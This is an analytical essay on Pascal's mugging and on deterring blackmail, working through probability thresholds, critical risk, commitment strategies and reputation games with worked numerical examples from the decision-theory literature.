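Pascal can't justify refusing on the grounds that other muggers will hear about him. If he gave up a wallet every day for fifty years, he would lose the equivalent of 18,250 happy days but, by his own calculation, gain about 1.8 million.

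### What Pascal could have said

Pascal could have denied that the value of happy days grows without limit. If nothing could be worth more to him than a million of them, the mugger's best promise would be worth a ten-billionth of a day. The mugger would have to ask for something almost worthless or persuade Pascal that the chance was more than 1 in a million. But a limit low enough to defeat every mugger may also be too low to reflect how bad real disasters can be.

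Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, shows how an opponent can win this way. A man in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes their beer also develops vaccines, and it will finish one in time only if it can pay its electricity bill, for which it needs another £2. The man asks Pascal to buy him a pint. Pascal gives the plague a probability of 1 in a billion and the rest of the story 1 in a million, or 10^−15 in all. But if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for the next billion years, about ten quadrillion lives are at stake, so the pint saves ten lives on average. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. That still leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (Balfour's mugger says 200, which seems to be a slip), and Pascal buys the pint.

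This mugger doesn't need magic or any number larger than those already in the literature on humanity's future. Suppose Pascal would pay up to £2 million to save a life, so that £2 is worth a millionth of a life. At a probability of 10^−15, he can refuse by appealing to an upper limit on value only if that limit is below a billion lives. He would then have to say that killing everyone now alive is no worse than killing a billion people.

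A more natural reply is that the bigger the promise, the less anyone should believe it. In Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Pascal refuses to give one probability for all promises. He says instead that the chance of receiving x days of bliss is

1 ÷ [10^6 × (x + 1,000)]

However large x is, such a promise is worth less than a millionth of a day, so the mugger stops naming a number of days. Pascal guesses there is a 1 in 2^x chance that the mugger was going to promise x days. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that whatever number x the mugger was going to promise, 2^x of his colleagues are silently promising the same. The 2^x colleagues cancel out the 1 in 2^x chance, so each possible promise adds x ÷ [10^6 × (x + 1,000)] to the total. As x grows, this amount approaches a millionth of a day, and because there are infinitely many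 possible promises, the total is infinite. Pascal doubts the story about the colleagues, so he divides the total by 1,000 quadrillion, but it is still infinite.

Pascal can escape by making his probabilities fall exponentially as the mugger's claims grow. The mugger accepts the mathematics but asks what reason Pascal has for changing his mind, apart from wanting to keep his wallet. If Pascal has to make his probabilities fall faster after every new claim, he isn't judging how likely the claims are.

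The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason that doesn't depend on the wallet. If the lives of N people depend on one person's choice, someone picked at random from among them has only about a 1 in N chance of being that person. So the probability should fall as fast as the number of victims rises. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who reasoned this way would have to reject every theory on which we can affect vast numbers of people, even if the evidence for it looked overwhelming. If N is a number like 3^^^^3, nobody could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to overcome a starting probability of 1 in N, so it would be hardly better than 0. In his original post, Yudkowsky also considered a penalty for hypotheses that need a lot of computing, but this would make it more likely that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop than that they are real.

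Hiller and Hasan prefer a reply modelled on an old objection to Pascal's wager, that for every god who rewards belief we can imagine another who punishes it. Some other being in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days for keeping his wallet. He hadn't thought of this being because only the mugger's offer had come to his attention. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel, and he can decide based on what is in the wallet.

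The mugger will answer that the two chances are not exactly equal, because he has given his word. With 10^18 days at stake on each side, even a small difference matters. If paying has a 10^−16 chance of bringing the reward and refusing has a chance 2% smaller, the difference is worth two days, which is more than the wallet is worth. Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's word is evidence against him, because a being with such powers would hardly need to beg for a wallet, whereas an ordinary swindler would. If the swindler is 1,000 times more likely to ask for one, the request alone divides the odds that the powers are real by 1,000.

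This is a good reason not to believe the mugger. But if his request makes the reward for paying less likely than the reward for refusing, then Pascal keeps his wallet because of an imaginary benefactor, and a slightly better magician could change his decision. Balfour extends the problem to ordinary errands. Driving to a shop near an embassy, for example, slightly raises the chance of a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with a story in which the other shop's bright orange packaging makes some future leader more irritable. The mugger agrees that Pascal can tell such a story about anything he does, but says this doesn't make the stories equally probable. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, a difference in probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion is worth one life in expectation. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of these risks cancel out.

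Pascal could also ignore the possibility. A fixed probability cut-off would let him do this, but it would also make him ignore long shots he ought to take. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, tries to distinguish those long shots from the possibilities that can be ignored. In one case, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord will release medicine for millions of children in return for your change, but only if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Even if both offers have the same expected value, most people would walk away from the man and accept the warlord's terms. Kaczmarek argues that this is because snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits our picture of how the world works, while magic would force us to throw that picture out. He proposes that a rational agent may ignore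 outlandish possibilities, however large the stakes.

Kaczmarek first considers measuring outlandishness only by how much of our picture of the world would have to change. But suppose someone finds two theories of physics equally likely, and a device in his garage would destroy the world if one of them were true. Under the other theory this is extremely far-fetched, so on average it might count as far-fetched enough to ignore. Kaczmarek therefore counts a possibility as outlandish only if the models of the world in which it occurs together have a tiny share of the agent's credence. This brings back a cut-off, now applied to models, and an opponent can argue about which side of it his story falls on. Balfour's mugger could also point out that plagues, vaccines and unpaid electricity bills break no laws of nature.

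### Allowing for one's own mistakes

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about his good fortune, and Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is preying on people like him. Pascal is delighted, but Arnauld asks whether Pascal can trust himself to estimate such small probabilities in a dark alley, where the difference between 10^−16 and 10^−19 could turn a good deal into a bad one.

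In a simple model, half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest, given how they look, and half have a 10^−20 chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so the average chance that a mugger he meets is honest is about 5 × 10^−17, whatever he guesses. Each mugger asks Pascal for his guess, then promises enough to make the deal look 50% better than fair according to that guess.

- If he guesses 10^−16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days. These are really worth about 0.75 of a day on average, less than the wallet, so he should plan to refuse.
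- If he guesses 10^−20, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^20 days. These are worth about 7,500, so he should plan to accept.

Pascal should therefore refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest. When someone strikes him as especially untrustworthy, his guess is more likely to be too low, and a mugger has to promise more to match a low guess. The plan doesn't even protect him from the original mugger, whose offer seemed to be worth 100 days and is still worth about 50 after the correction.

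Arnauld adds that people may tend to overestimate tiny probabilities. Someone whose estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low will be too high on average, because the average of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 is about 3.7 × 10^−15, well above the middle figure. A larger bias would justify a larger correction. But any such correction divides the value of the offer by a finite number, and the mugger can multiply the offer by a larger one. Arnauld's advice is more useful when nobody is adjusting the promise in response, such as when a donor compares mosquito nets with a speculative project that will probably fail but might help far more people.

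*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a person who commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail can dismiss Yudkowsky's stranger, because he makes a threat. But Bostrom's mugger offers a trade, so the commitment doesn't require her to refuse him.

### "How sure are you of your rule?"

Suppose Pascal adopts a rule for turning muggers away. The mugger can then ask how sure he is that the rule is right. If Pascal says 99%, the mugger offers 100 times as much as before, or 10^20 days. If the rule is wrong and Pascal should simply maximise expected value, the offer is worth 10,000 days. A 1% chance of that is worth 100 days, and the wallet is worth one, so Pascal again seems to be 99 days better off if he pays. If he were 99.9999% sure of the rule, the mugger would only have to multiply the offer by another 10,000.

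This calculation assumes that Pascal should choose between rules by maximising expected value, which contradicts the rule. He can consistently apply the rule to his doubts about it, since a 1% chance of a 10^−16 chance is just a smaller chance. That won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the rule, but it does mean that Pascal can't weigh the rule by its expected value like any other uncertain claim. If he did, he would abandon it when the stakes were enormous, which is when he needs it.

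The mugger's question is still fair in other settings. The blogger Scott Alexander asks us to imagine a computer model that gives a politician a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. We shouldn't be that confident, because the chance that the model contains an error is greater than one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the race is a toss-up. The politician's chance of losing is then about 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. Alexander was criticizing a creationist who put the odds against a cell arising by chance at 10^4,478,296 to 1. If we can be only 99% sure that an argument is sound, it can't reduce the probability of the alternative by more than a factor of about 100, however extreme the odds it gives.

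If a person's argument turns out to be flawed, she falls back on whatever else she knows. A 1% chance of a mistake in her reasoning therefore doesn't imply a 1% chance that her opponent is telling the truth, though he may say it does. Suppose she has an argument that puts the probability of the man's magic at 10^−16, and without it she would say 10^−12. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, her credence should be about 0.01 × 10^−12, or 10^−14. That is 100 times her original figure, but only a trillionth of the 1% he is asking for.

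The philosopher David Thorstad describes a similar move in debates about longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the distant future. He calls it the nontrivial probability gambit. A critic objects that a claim is implausible and lacks sufficient evidence. A defender replies that the claim needn't be likely, because with stakes this high, even a 1% chance that it is true would be enough. Thorstad's main example is the "time of perils", the hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If it is true, surviving the present danger could secure an immense future.

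Thorstad replies that we can always invent more claims with enormous stakes. In one of his, everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. At most 100 mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of 1%, and we could easily invent thousands, so most of them must have far less. The detailed versions of the time of perils hypothesis also combine four claims: the risk is very high this century, it falls within a few centuries, it falls by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more, and it then stays low for a million years or longer. If each claim had a one in ten chance given the ones before it, the hypothesis would have a probability of 1 in 10,000. If someone relies on a 1% chance six times in one argument, the combined probability is 1 in a trillion.

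Richard Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticises, says that he wasn't defending any particular number. He was arguing that showing a hypothesis is probably false isn't enough to show that we can ignore it. The break-even condition supports this, since a 1% doubt should change the decision if L is large enough compared with g. But the condition gives very different answers at 1% and at 1 in 10 billion, and it can't settle which figure is right. Pointing out that the hypothesis can't be ruled out doesn't settle this either, because that is true at both probabilities.

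### When a persuasive argument is evidence

How much an argument should move her depends on how likely she would have been to hear it if she were right. Suppose her credence in p is 0.9999, or odds of 9,999 to 1, and someone who would profit from changing her mind looks for a persuasive argument against p. He would find one with probability 0.9 if p were false. He would also find one with probability 0.6 if p were true, because a clever and determined person can find a plausible argument against most true propositions. Hearing his argument divides her odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which brings them to 6,666 to 1.

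An impartial source would also produce such an argument with probability 0.9 if p were false, but with probability only 0.001 if p were true. An argument from this source therefore divides her odds on p by 900, to about 11 to 1. The table also includes a speaker who could argue equally well against anything.

| Who makes the argument | Probability if p is false | Probability if p is true | Her credence in p afterwards |
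|---|---|---|---|
| An interested party | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 0.99985 |
| An impartial source | 0.9 | 0.001 | about 0.917 |
| Someone who can argue for anything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9999 |

She may find all three arguments equally convincing. To tell them apart, she has to ask how hard the speaker looked, how skilled he is, and whether he would have told her if he had found nothing. An interested party who fails to find an argument also gives her evidence. His chance of failing is 0.4 if p is true and 0.1 if it is false, so his silence multiplies her odds on p by 4.

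These figures apply to an argument that she can judge only by how persuasive it sounds. If she can check the argument herself, the speaker's motives matter much less. For example, a swindler can prove to her that 57 isn't prime by pointing out that it is 3 × 19, because she can do the multiplication herself.

Pascal's mugger has a weaker argument than the interested party. He argues that his story might be true, but Pascal already gave it a credence ε above 0. The mugger would say the same thing whether or not he had magic powers, and someone who really had them might not bother. By Bayes' theorem, Pascal has no reason to raise ε, and perhaps some reason to lower it. But the mugger can still promise a larger reward, and Bayes' theorem alone doesn't rule out that a large enough promise would outweigh a small ε.

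Even a weak argument can matter when a decision is close. Hearing the interested party lowers her break-even ratio of loss to gain from 9,999 to 6,666. If she stands to lose 8,000 times what she could gain, his argument should change her choice, even though it lowered her credence by only 0.00005.

### Refusing to listen

Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his own theories. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him, then the rebuttals did, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, and decided to believe the professors. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing to him as true ones, then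 how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence that it is true, as in the last row of the table.

He recommends this attitude for most people most of the time, though he still trusts his own reasoning in most areas. Without it, he thinks, any smooth-talking businessman or politician could persuade an uneducated person of anything. One of his examples is Pascal's mugging. He has never heard a coherent argument against it, or met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly. But he admits that only people who never develop this attitude can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong, though they are also more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths.

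The philosopher Saul Kripke posed a paradox that seems to justify a far more general refusal. If I know that p is true, then I know that any evidence against p is misleading. I don't want to be misled, so I should ignore all evidence against anything I know. Gilbert Harman, who published the puzzle in 1973, answered that new evidence can destroy the knowledge this reasoning depends on. I may know today that any future evidence against p will be misleading, but once I have such evidence, I may no longer know p, and then I can't dismiss the evidence on that ground.

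A woman whose credence in p is 0.9999 should be 99.99% sure that any argument against p has a false conclusion. But if the impartial source then produces such an argument, she should be only about 91.7% sure that its conclusion is false. The dogmatist wrongly keeps using 99.99% after the argument has appeared. The woman can round her credence up to 1 when she decides how to act, but if she also does so when she decides whether to listen, no evidence about p will ever seem worth hearing.

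She should listen only if what she hears could improve her choice. Suppose g is 1 and L is 1,000, so that she favours the bolder act before listening.

If the impartial source has an argument, she should switch to the cautious act. The probability that p is false and she hears an argument is 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009, and in that case she saves 1,000 by switching. The probability that p is true and she hears one is 0.001, and in that case she loses 1 by switching. Listening is therefore worth about 0.09 − 0.001 = 0.089, and refusing to listen is a mistake unless listening itself would lose her more than that.

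The interested party's argument should not change her choice, because 1,000 is well below the new break-even point of 6,666. She therefore loses nothing by not listening to him. If she would switch to the cautious act whenever she heard a good argument, she does better to avoid him. Listening would spare her a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.00009 but make her lose 1 with probability 0.6, leaving her about 0.51 worse off on average. This is the strongest argument for epistemic learned helplessness, which protects people who know that they can't discount an argument as much as they should.

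If L were 8,000, the same refusal would be a mistake for someone who could weigh the argument properly. She would gain 0.00009 × 8,000 = 0.72 by listening to the interested party and lose 0.6, for a net gain of about 0.12. Refusing to listen is a clearer mistake when she could easily check the claim herself, or when the speaker would be unlikely to make it if her belief were true. Similarly, a driver who has decided to ignore arguments against trusting her brakes should still take it seriously if they squeal.

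## What must be certain for a refusal to pay blackmail to deter it?

A blackmailer may leave a woman alone because he expects her to refuse. If she wants to treat something as certain when she deals with him, she could choose any of three propositions:

- The threat is empty.
- She will refuse to pay.
- Threateners leave people alone if they expect them to refuse.

These are easy to confuse because each seems to favour refusing. But a policy of refusing can be right even for someone who is sure the threat is real.

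### Critical risk

Ellsberg treats blackmail as a game in which the victim resists or complies, and the threatener punishes her or accepts the outcome. If she complies, she loses the demand, d. If she resists, there is a probability s that he carries out the threat and she suffers the harm, H. Resisting therefore costs her sH on average, and if she decides case by case, she should pay when

s > d ÷ H

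Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, calls this break-even point the victim's critical risk. For a demand of $1,000 and a harm she values at $1 million, it is 0.001. For the woman who faced a demand for $50, it was 0.00005. She paid because her credence that the man would hurt her was 0.0001, twice as high.

The threatener has to make the risk she perceives greater than her critical risk, either by raising the first or by lowering the second. Ellsberg uses this idea to compare two American threats. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leaders could remove their missiles without endangering their survival, and President Kennedy made this easier by privately promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Strong public support made his ultimatum believable. Two years later, the United States tried to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency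 in the South. North Vietnam's critical risk looked much higher than the Soviet Union's had been and the risk it perceived looked much lower, and the United States could do little about either. Its threats and the bombing that followed both failed. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* later gave critical risk a firmer basis in game theory by modelling a nuclear crisis as bargaining between states with incomplete information.

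*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) shows that a blackmailer who can't bind himself to carry out a threat can't extract money with it if carrying it out would hurt him too, because once the victim refuses, the blackmailer does better to let the matter drop. According to Ellsberg, the blackmailer has three ways around this besides binding himself. He can put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the blackmailer to do, or appear irrational.

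If the victim's critical risk is 0.001, the blackmailer only has to persuade her that the chance he means it is slightly more than one in a thousand. Making the threat may be enough. An InvestSMART article about Ellsberg's lecture points out that a grandmother who tries to extort money from a bank has already shown that she is a little out of the ordinary. So a blackmailer has good reason to argue about s, and a victim who decides case by case has to win that argument every time.

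### Binding oneself to refuse

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes how a bargainer can gain by making some of his own options worse. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

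A potential victim can do the same by arranging to forfeit a sum F if she ever pays a blackmailer. Giving in then costs her d + F, so she will refuse as long as d + F is more than sH. If the blackmailer demands $1,000 and is sure to carry out a threat that would cost her $1 million, F has to be more than $999,000. If there is only a 1% chance that he will act, F has to be more than $9,000. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, points out that a penalty too small to change the choice is just a loss. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes a passage about blackmail, according to which a severe and certain penalty for paying can protect a potential victim.

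The seller can try to undo the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and a blackmailer could do the same. Schelling suggests betting with so many people that nobody could negotiate with them all. It may be simpler for the victim to make herself unable to comply. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock. A robber who reads the sign has nothing to gain by threatening the driver, even if he is willing to shoot. Similarly, banks put time locks on their vaults, and Yale protected its instructors from students' threats by not allowing them to change a grade after recording it.

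These defences work only if the threatener knows about them in time. Schelling says the target should show her obstinacy before the threatener commits himself to the threat. If she shows it afterwards, he may already be unable to back down, and both of them lose. Whether she should still refuse at that point is a separate question. Genuine obstinacy may be the best protection, because it is more convincing than a clever person's imitation.

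### How firmly does she have to refuse?

Few people can make it impossible for themselves to pay, so it matters how much doubt about her refusal a victim can afford to leave. Suppose a threatener expects her to pay with probability q. It costs him c to make the threat. If she refuses, he carries it out with probability s, which costs him k. His expected profit is

qd − (1 − q)sk − c

and this is positive only if

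q > (c + sk) ÷ (d + sk)

Suppose the blackmailer demands 1,000 and always carries out a refused threat. The table compares a costly threat (c = 50, k = 200) with a cheap one (c = 1, k = 0).

| Probability that she pays | His profit from the costly threat | His profit from the cheap threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −250 | −1 |
| 0.001 | about −249 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −238 | 9 |
| 0.2 | −10 | 199 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 249 |

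For the costly threat, the threshold is 250 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.21. A woman who refuses 99% of the time deters him just as well as one who always refuses, since he would lose money on average by threatening either. Even refusing 80% of the time is enough to deter him.

For the cheap threat, the threshold is 0.001. The blackmailer expects to gain 9 from threatening a woman who refuses 99% of the time, and 9 million if he sends the same message to a million people like her. To deter him, they would have to refuse more than 99.9% of the time. Rounding "I will almost certainly refuse" up to "I will refuse" ignores the small chance of payment that makes his threats profitable.

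The blackmailer can lower the threshold by asking for more. At a demand of 5,000, the costly threat is profitable if she gives in more than about 4.8% of the time. If he is only bluffing, s is 0 and he never incurs k, so at the original demand he makes money if more than one victim in twenty pays. The police can raise the threshold. The InvestSMART article cites Judge Richard Posner's point that a victim whose secret has come out has nothing more to lose by reporting the crime. If the risk of prison raises k to 5,000, the threshold for the original demand is about 0.84, and the blackmailer should approach only people who are very likely to pay.

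### When refusing costs more than paying

Some people will threaten her even if they are sure that she won't pay. They may hate her, misjudge her, or enjoy carrying out threats. Let r be the share of these unresponsive threateners among all the people who would threaten someone known to pay. Suppose that a known payer always receives a threat and pays d, while a known refuser receives one only from the unresponsive share. The payer loses d, and the refuser loses rsH on average, so refusing is the better policy only if

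r < d ÷ (sH)

With d = 1,000, H = 1,000,000 and s = 1, r has to be below 0.001. If more than one threatener in a thousand is unresponsive, she would do better to be known as someone who pays.

The same break-even condition applies here to a different proposition, p, that a threatener would leave a known refuser alone. If p is true, her policy saves her g = d. If p is false, she loses L = sH − d. The largest doubt about p that she can ignore is g ÷ (g + L), which equals d ÷ (sH). A victim who decides case by case applies the same formula to the proposition that the threat is empty. When she chooses a policy in advance, the question becomes how threateners choose their victims, instead of what one man will do if she refuses.

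| Proposition | How probable it has to be |
|---|---|
| The threat is empty | No minimum |
| She will refuse to pay | More than 0.79 for the costly threat, more than 0.999 for the cheap one |
| A threatener would leave a known refuser alone | More than 0.999 |

These figures assume that the threatener is certain to act, so if r is below 0.001, refusing is the better policy even when s is 1. If he is less likely to act, refusing can still be the better policy with a larger share of unresponsive threateners. For the woman facing a demand for $50, sH was only $100, so refusing was the better policy if fewer than half of such men were unresponsive.

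He can still argue that H is larger. If the harm were $10 million, the limit on r would fall to 0.0001. But the formula uses the average harm that unresponsive threateners would actually do, and naming a bigger figure doesn't change that average much unless she believes it. This reply fails against Pascal's mugger, whose figures are large enough to dominate the average.

The comparison assumes that everyone knows her policy, that unresponsive threateners demand the same amount and do the same harm as the others, and that a payer receives only one demand. The formula gives how rare unresponsive kidnappers or hackers have to be, but field data are needed to estimate how common they are.

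The assumption of a single demand is the least realistic, and it favours paying. If a payer faces n demands for each demand that an unresponsive threatener makes on a refuser, the limit becomes nd ÷ (sH). A blackmailer who collects $1,000 a month for ten years makes 120 demands, which raises the limit from 0.001 to 0.12. Paying may also fail to prevent the harm. If the blackmailer carries out the threat 1% of the time even after the victim pays a single demand, paying costs her $11,000 on average instead of $1,000, and the limit is 0.011.

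There are good reasons to expect more demands. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) models two parties who bargain repeatedly, one making offers and the other only accepting or rejecting them. If the weakest type of responder accepts a bad first offer, the proposer learns her type and from then on offers the least she will take. So she has reason to reject the first bad offer, unless it is good enough to make up for all the worse ones that will follow. Hwang finds that the responder may do better by setting a threshold at the start and automatically rejecting anything below it, but this works only if the proposer is likely to be willing to meet the threshold.

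Shavell and Spier find that repeated payments can keep a victim safe. In their model, the threatener can't promise to stop after she pays, and he can carry out the threat only once. Suppose he would gain by carrying it out, for example because a newspaper would buy the photographs. If there is a known last payment, he will sell the photographs after receiving it, so she has no reason to make it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so she never pays and he sells the photographs. If the payments have no fixed end, she may keep paying indefinitely, because he would lose future payments by selling.

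### "I am the kind who would do it anyway"

A known refuser might want to make an exception for unresponsive threateners. Her policy doesn't deter them, so when one threatens her, paying him $1,000 looks better than losing $1 million. But if she makes this exception, every other threatener will want to appear unresponsive.

Suppose that r is 0.0005, so that refusing everyone costs her $500 on average. If she announces that she will pay anyone who says her policy makes no difference to him, everyone who would have threatened a payer can say this, and she loses $1,000. If only truly unresponsive threateners could prove what they were, the same exception would cost her 0.0005 × $1,000, or 50 cents, on average. So compared with refusing everyone, the exception saves her $499.50 if the evidence can't be faked, and costs her an extra $500 if anyone can fake it.

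A responsive threatener who can fake it at a cost of f gains d − c − f, so with c = 50 it is worth his while unless f is more than 950. Furious letters and claims of insanity cost him nothing, so they shouldn't change her odds. Schelling makes a similar point about bargaining in general, that talk can be easy, while a move that involves a loss or a risk, or closes off an option, is a kind of evidence. Honest people have this problem too. A prisoner being tortured for a secret he doesn't know can't prove his ignorance by talking.

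If a man has irrevocably bound himself to carry out his threat, she should raise s, perhaps to 1, but that doesn't show that he would have threatened someone he knew would refuse. If she pays everyone who has bound himself, he will do it to earn the 950. Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century account of bards in western India who carried treasure through dangerous country. If robbers approached, a bard would threaten to wound himself and finally to kill himself, and he would carry out the threat. Most robbers feared the disgrace and the guilt of his death. No one could doubt that a bard meant it. But the account adds that the bards sacrificed themselves to preserve the standing that their caste's importance depended on, which suggests that the custom lasted because it worked.

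To show that he is unresponsive, a threatener would need a history of threatening people he knew would refuse, and of carrying out those threats at his own expense. At 250 each, four such threats cost him 1,000, which is more than the 950 he could gain by convincing one victim. But if he can use the same record on ten victims, he gains far more than he spent. The record is good evidence only if it cost him more than he could hope to collect from everyone he could show it to. Hatred of one particular victim is more convincing, because he can't use it to frighten anyone else. But if he hates her, he may not stop when she pays.

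### Policies that nobody can see

A threatener responds to what he believes about his target's policy. If he can't tell one person's policy from another's, he will go by how often people like his target pay, so refusal protects her only if enough of the others refuse too. Suppose that 300 people in a town of 1,000 would pay and 700 would refuse. The costly threat is profitable when the share of payers is above 0.21, so he threatens everyone. A woman who would refuse but can't show it then suffers the harm and deters nobody. If 92 of the payers became refusers, the share of payers would fall to 0.208 and he would leave the whole town alone, but none of them could bring this about by changing only her own mind.

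Partial publicity may not help much. Suppose a threatener learns of her policy with probability v before choosing his victims. If he hasn't heard of it, he will threaten her, so she has to count him as unresponsive. With r = 0.0005 and the limit still at 0.001, v must be above about 0.9995. Schelling calls a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. A company or a government can publish a rule against paying and let others check its accounts, but a private person with a secret can hardly advertise that she would refuse to pay to keep it.

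*Factors of extortion scenarios* concludes that it isn't clear victims would be safe from threats even if each side could read the other's source code. It mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because he can make commitments that the better predictor can verify. By this argument, people would have the advantage over an AI system that could predict them perfectly but was opaque to them.

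Both sides can also commit themselves. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, each of whom is bound as soon as he signs. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then they can't make a deal. In the same way, a victim may commit to refusing no matter what a threatener does, while he commits to making the threat and punishing refusal no matter what her policy is. He wants to be unresponsive for the same reason that she does, so r depends on more than human nature and can rise if threateners come to believe that victims will notice their commitments and give way. A potential victim does have one advantage, which is that she can adopt her policy years before any particular threatener has thought of her, and he can still walk away without losing anything when he hears of it.

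### Blackmail, bargaining and warnings

Someone who refuses all blackmail needs to recognise it. The legal definition won't help her, because whether the threatened act is lawful makes no difference to deterrence. *Blackmail* (Berman, 2010) begins with the general rule that if an act is permissible, so is threatening to do it. Blackmail is the well-known exception, since someone who may lawfully reveal an affair can commit a crime by demanding money not to.

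The payoffs in blackmail look the same as in ordinary trade. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the two sides are in effect negotiating a price for not carrying out the threat, and any agreement leaves both better off than the worst case. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* says the difference is that a trade improves on the default of being left alone, and blackmail doesn't. But once someone has made a demand, that default is no longer possible, so the victim has to compare her options with something that can't happen. Without a default, not blowing up her car would count as a generous gift. The essay suggests that people may rely here on an intuition they can't reduce to a rule.

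In the discussion of that essay, one commenter proposes asking what the other person would do if he thought she couldn't respond to incentives. By this test, a passer-by who demands $1,000 to save a drowning child is blackmailing the parent if he would otherwise have saved the child for nothing, but offering a trade if he would otherwise have walked on. The commenter recognizes that this gives people a reason to become callous, so that their threats look like offers. Another commenter suggests asking whether she wants the other person to choose her or someone else, since she wants traders to come to her and blackmailers to go elsewhere. This test is easier to apply and directly concerns the effect of her policy. Some cases remain disputed, such as a firefighters' strike, in which the city and the union may each accuse the other of blackmail.

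Schelling separates threats from warnings. A landowner who says he will call the police on a trespasser is usually giving a warning, because he would have reason to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would rather not do it. In the model, k is negative for someone who would gain from carrying out the harmful act. With c = 50, k = −300 and s = 1, that person comes out 250 ahead even if the target is certain to refuse, so refusal cannot deter them.

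Every warning that a refuser mistakes for blackmail counts as an unresponsive threat. If she stops paying her mortgage because she treats the lender's warning as blackmail, for example, she will lose her house without deterring anyone. If 1 in 500 of the demands that she classes as blackmail are really warnings, r is at least 0.002, which is twice the limit when the demand is $1,000 and the harm is $1 million. When the harm is only $20,000, the limit is 0.05, so misjudging one demand in 25 would not by itself exceed it.

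### Paying now and then

A threatener loses money whenever q is below the threshold, so a victim doesn't have to refuse every time to deter him. She could pay with a fixed probability just below the threshold.

The idea is easiest to see in a game where one player proposes how to split $10, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair, but the first offers her $4 and keeps $6. If she accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, he gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he gains nothing by being unfair, but they still reach a deal most of the time. With blackmail, the corresponding aim is to leave the blackmailer with slightly less, on average, than if he had never made the threat.

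Against the costly threat, she could pay 20% of the time. A responsive threatener would then lose 10 on average, so he would stay away. If an unresponsive one threatens her, her expected loss is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 800,200 instead of 1,000,000. The share of unresponsive threateners she can tolerate rises from 0.001 to about 0.00125. The gain is small, and it almost disappears against the cheap threat, because she could pay less than 0.1% of the time and still deter a responsive threatener.

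The policy is also fragile. If k is 50 instead of 200, the threshold falls to about 0.095, and the threatener earns 110 on average when she pays 20% of the time. At the original costs, he earns 790 on average if he raises his demand to 5,000, so she would have to lower q as the demand rose, keeping it below 250 ÷ (d + 200). She also has to make the random choice once and keep to it. If he can ask a second time at no extra cost, a 20% chance of payment becomes 36%, well above the original threshold. When she doesn't know his costs, or can't prove that she left the choice to chance, always refusing is safer.

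### Building a reputation

Someone who receives many threats can show her policy by how she responds to them. The economist Reinhard Selten found a surprising difficulty with this. In his game, which *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson 1982) takes up, a chain store faces a possible competitor in one town after another. Each competitor sees what happened in the earlier towns, then decides whether to enter. If it enters, the store can share the market or fight a price war that hurts both sides. In terms of blackmail, the store is the victim, entering is making a threat, sharing is paying, and fighting is refusing.

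When a victim faces a series of blackmailers, her reason to refuse early demands is to discourage later ones. The last blackmailer knows that she has nobody left to discourage and that paying him is better for her than refusing. He expects her to pay, so he threatens her. The second-to-last blackmailer can work this out. Refusing him wouldn't change what the last one does, so she has no reason to refuse him either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier blackmailer, so she pays them all.

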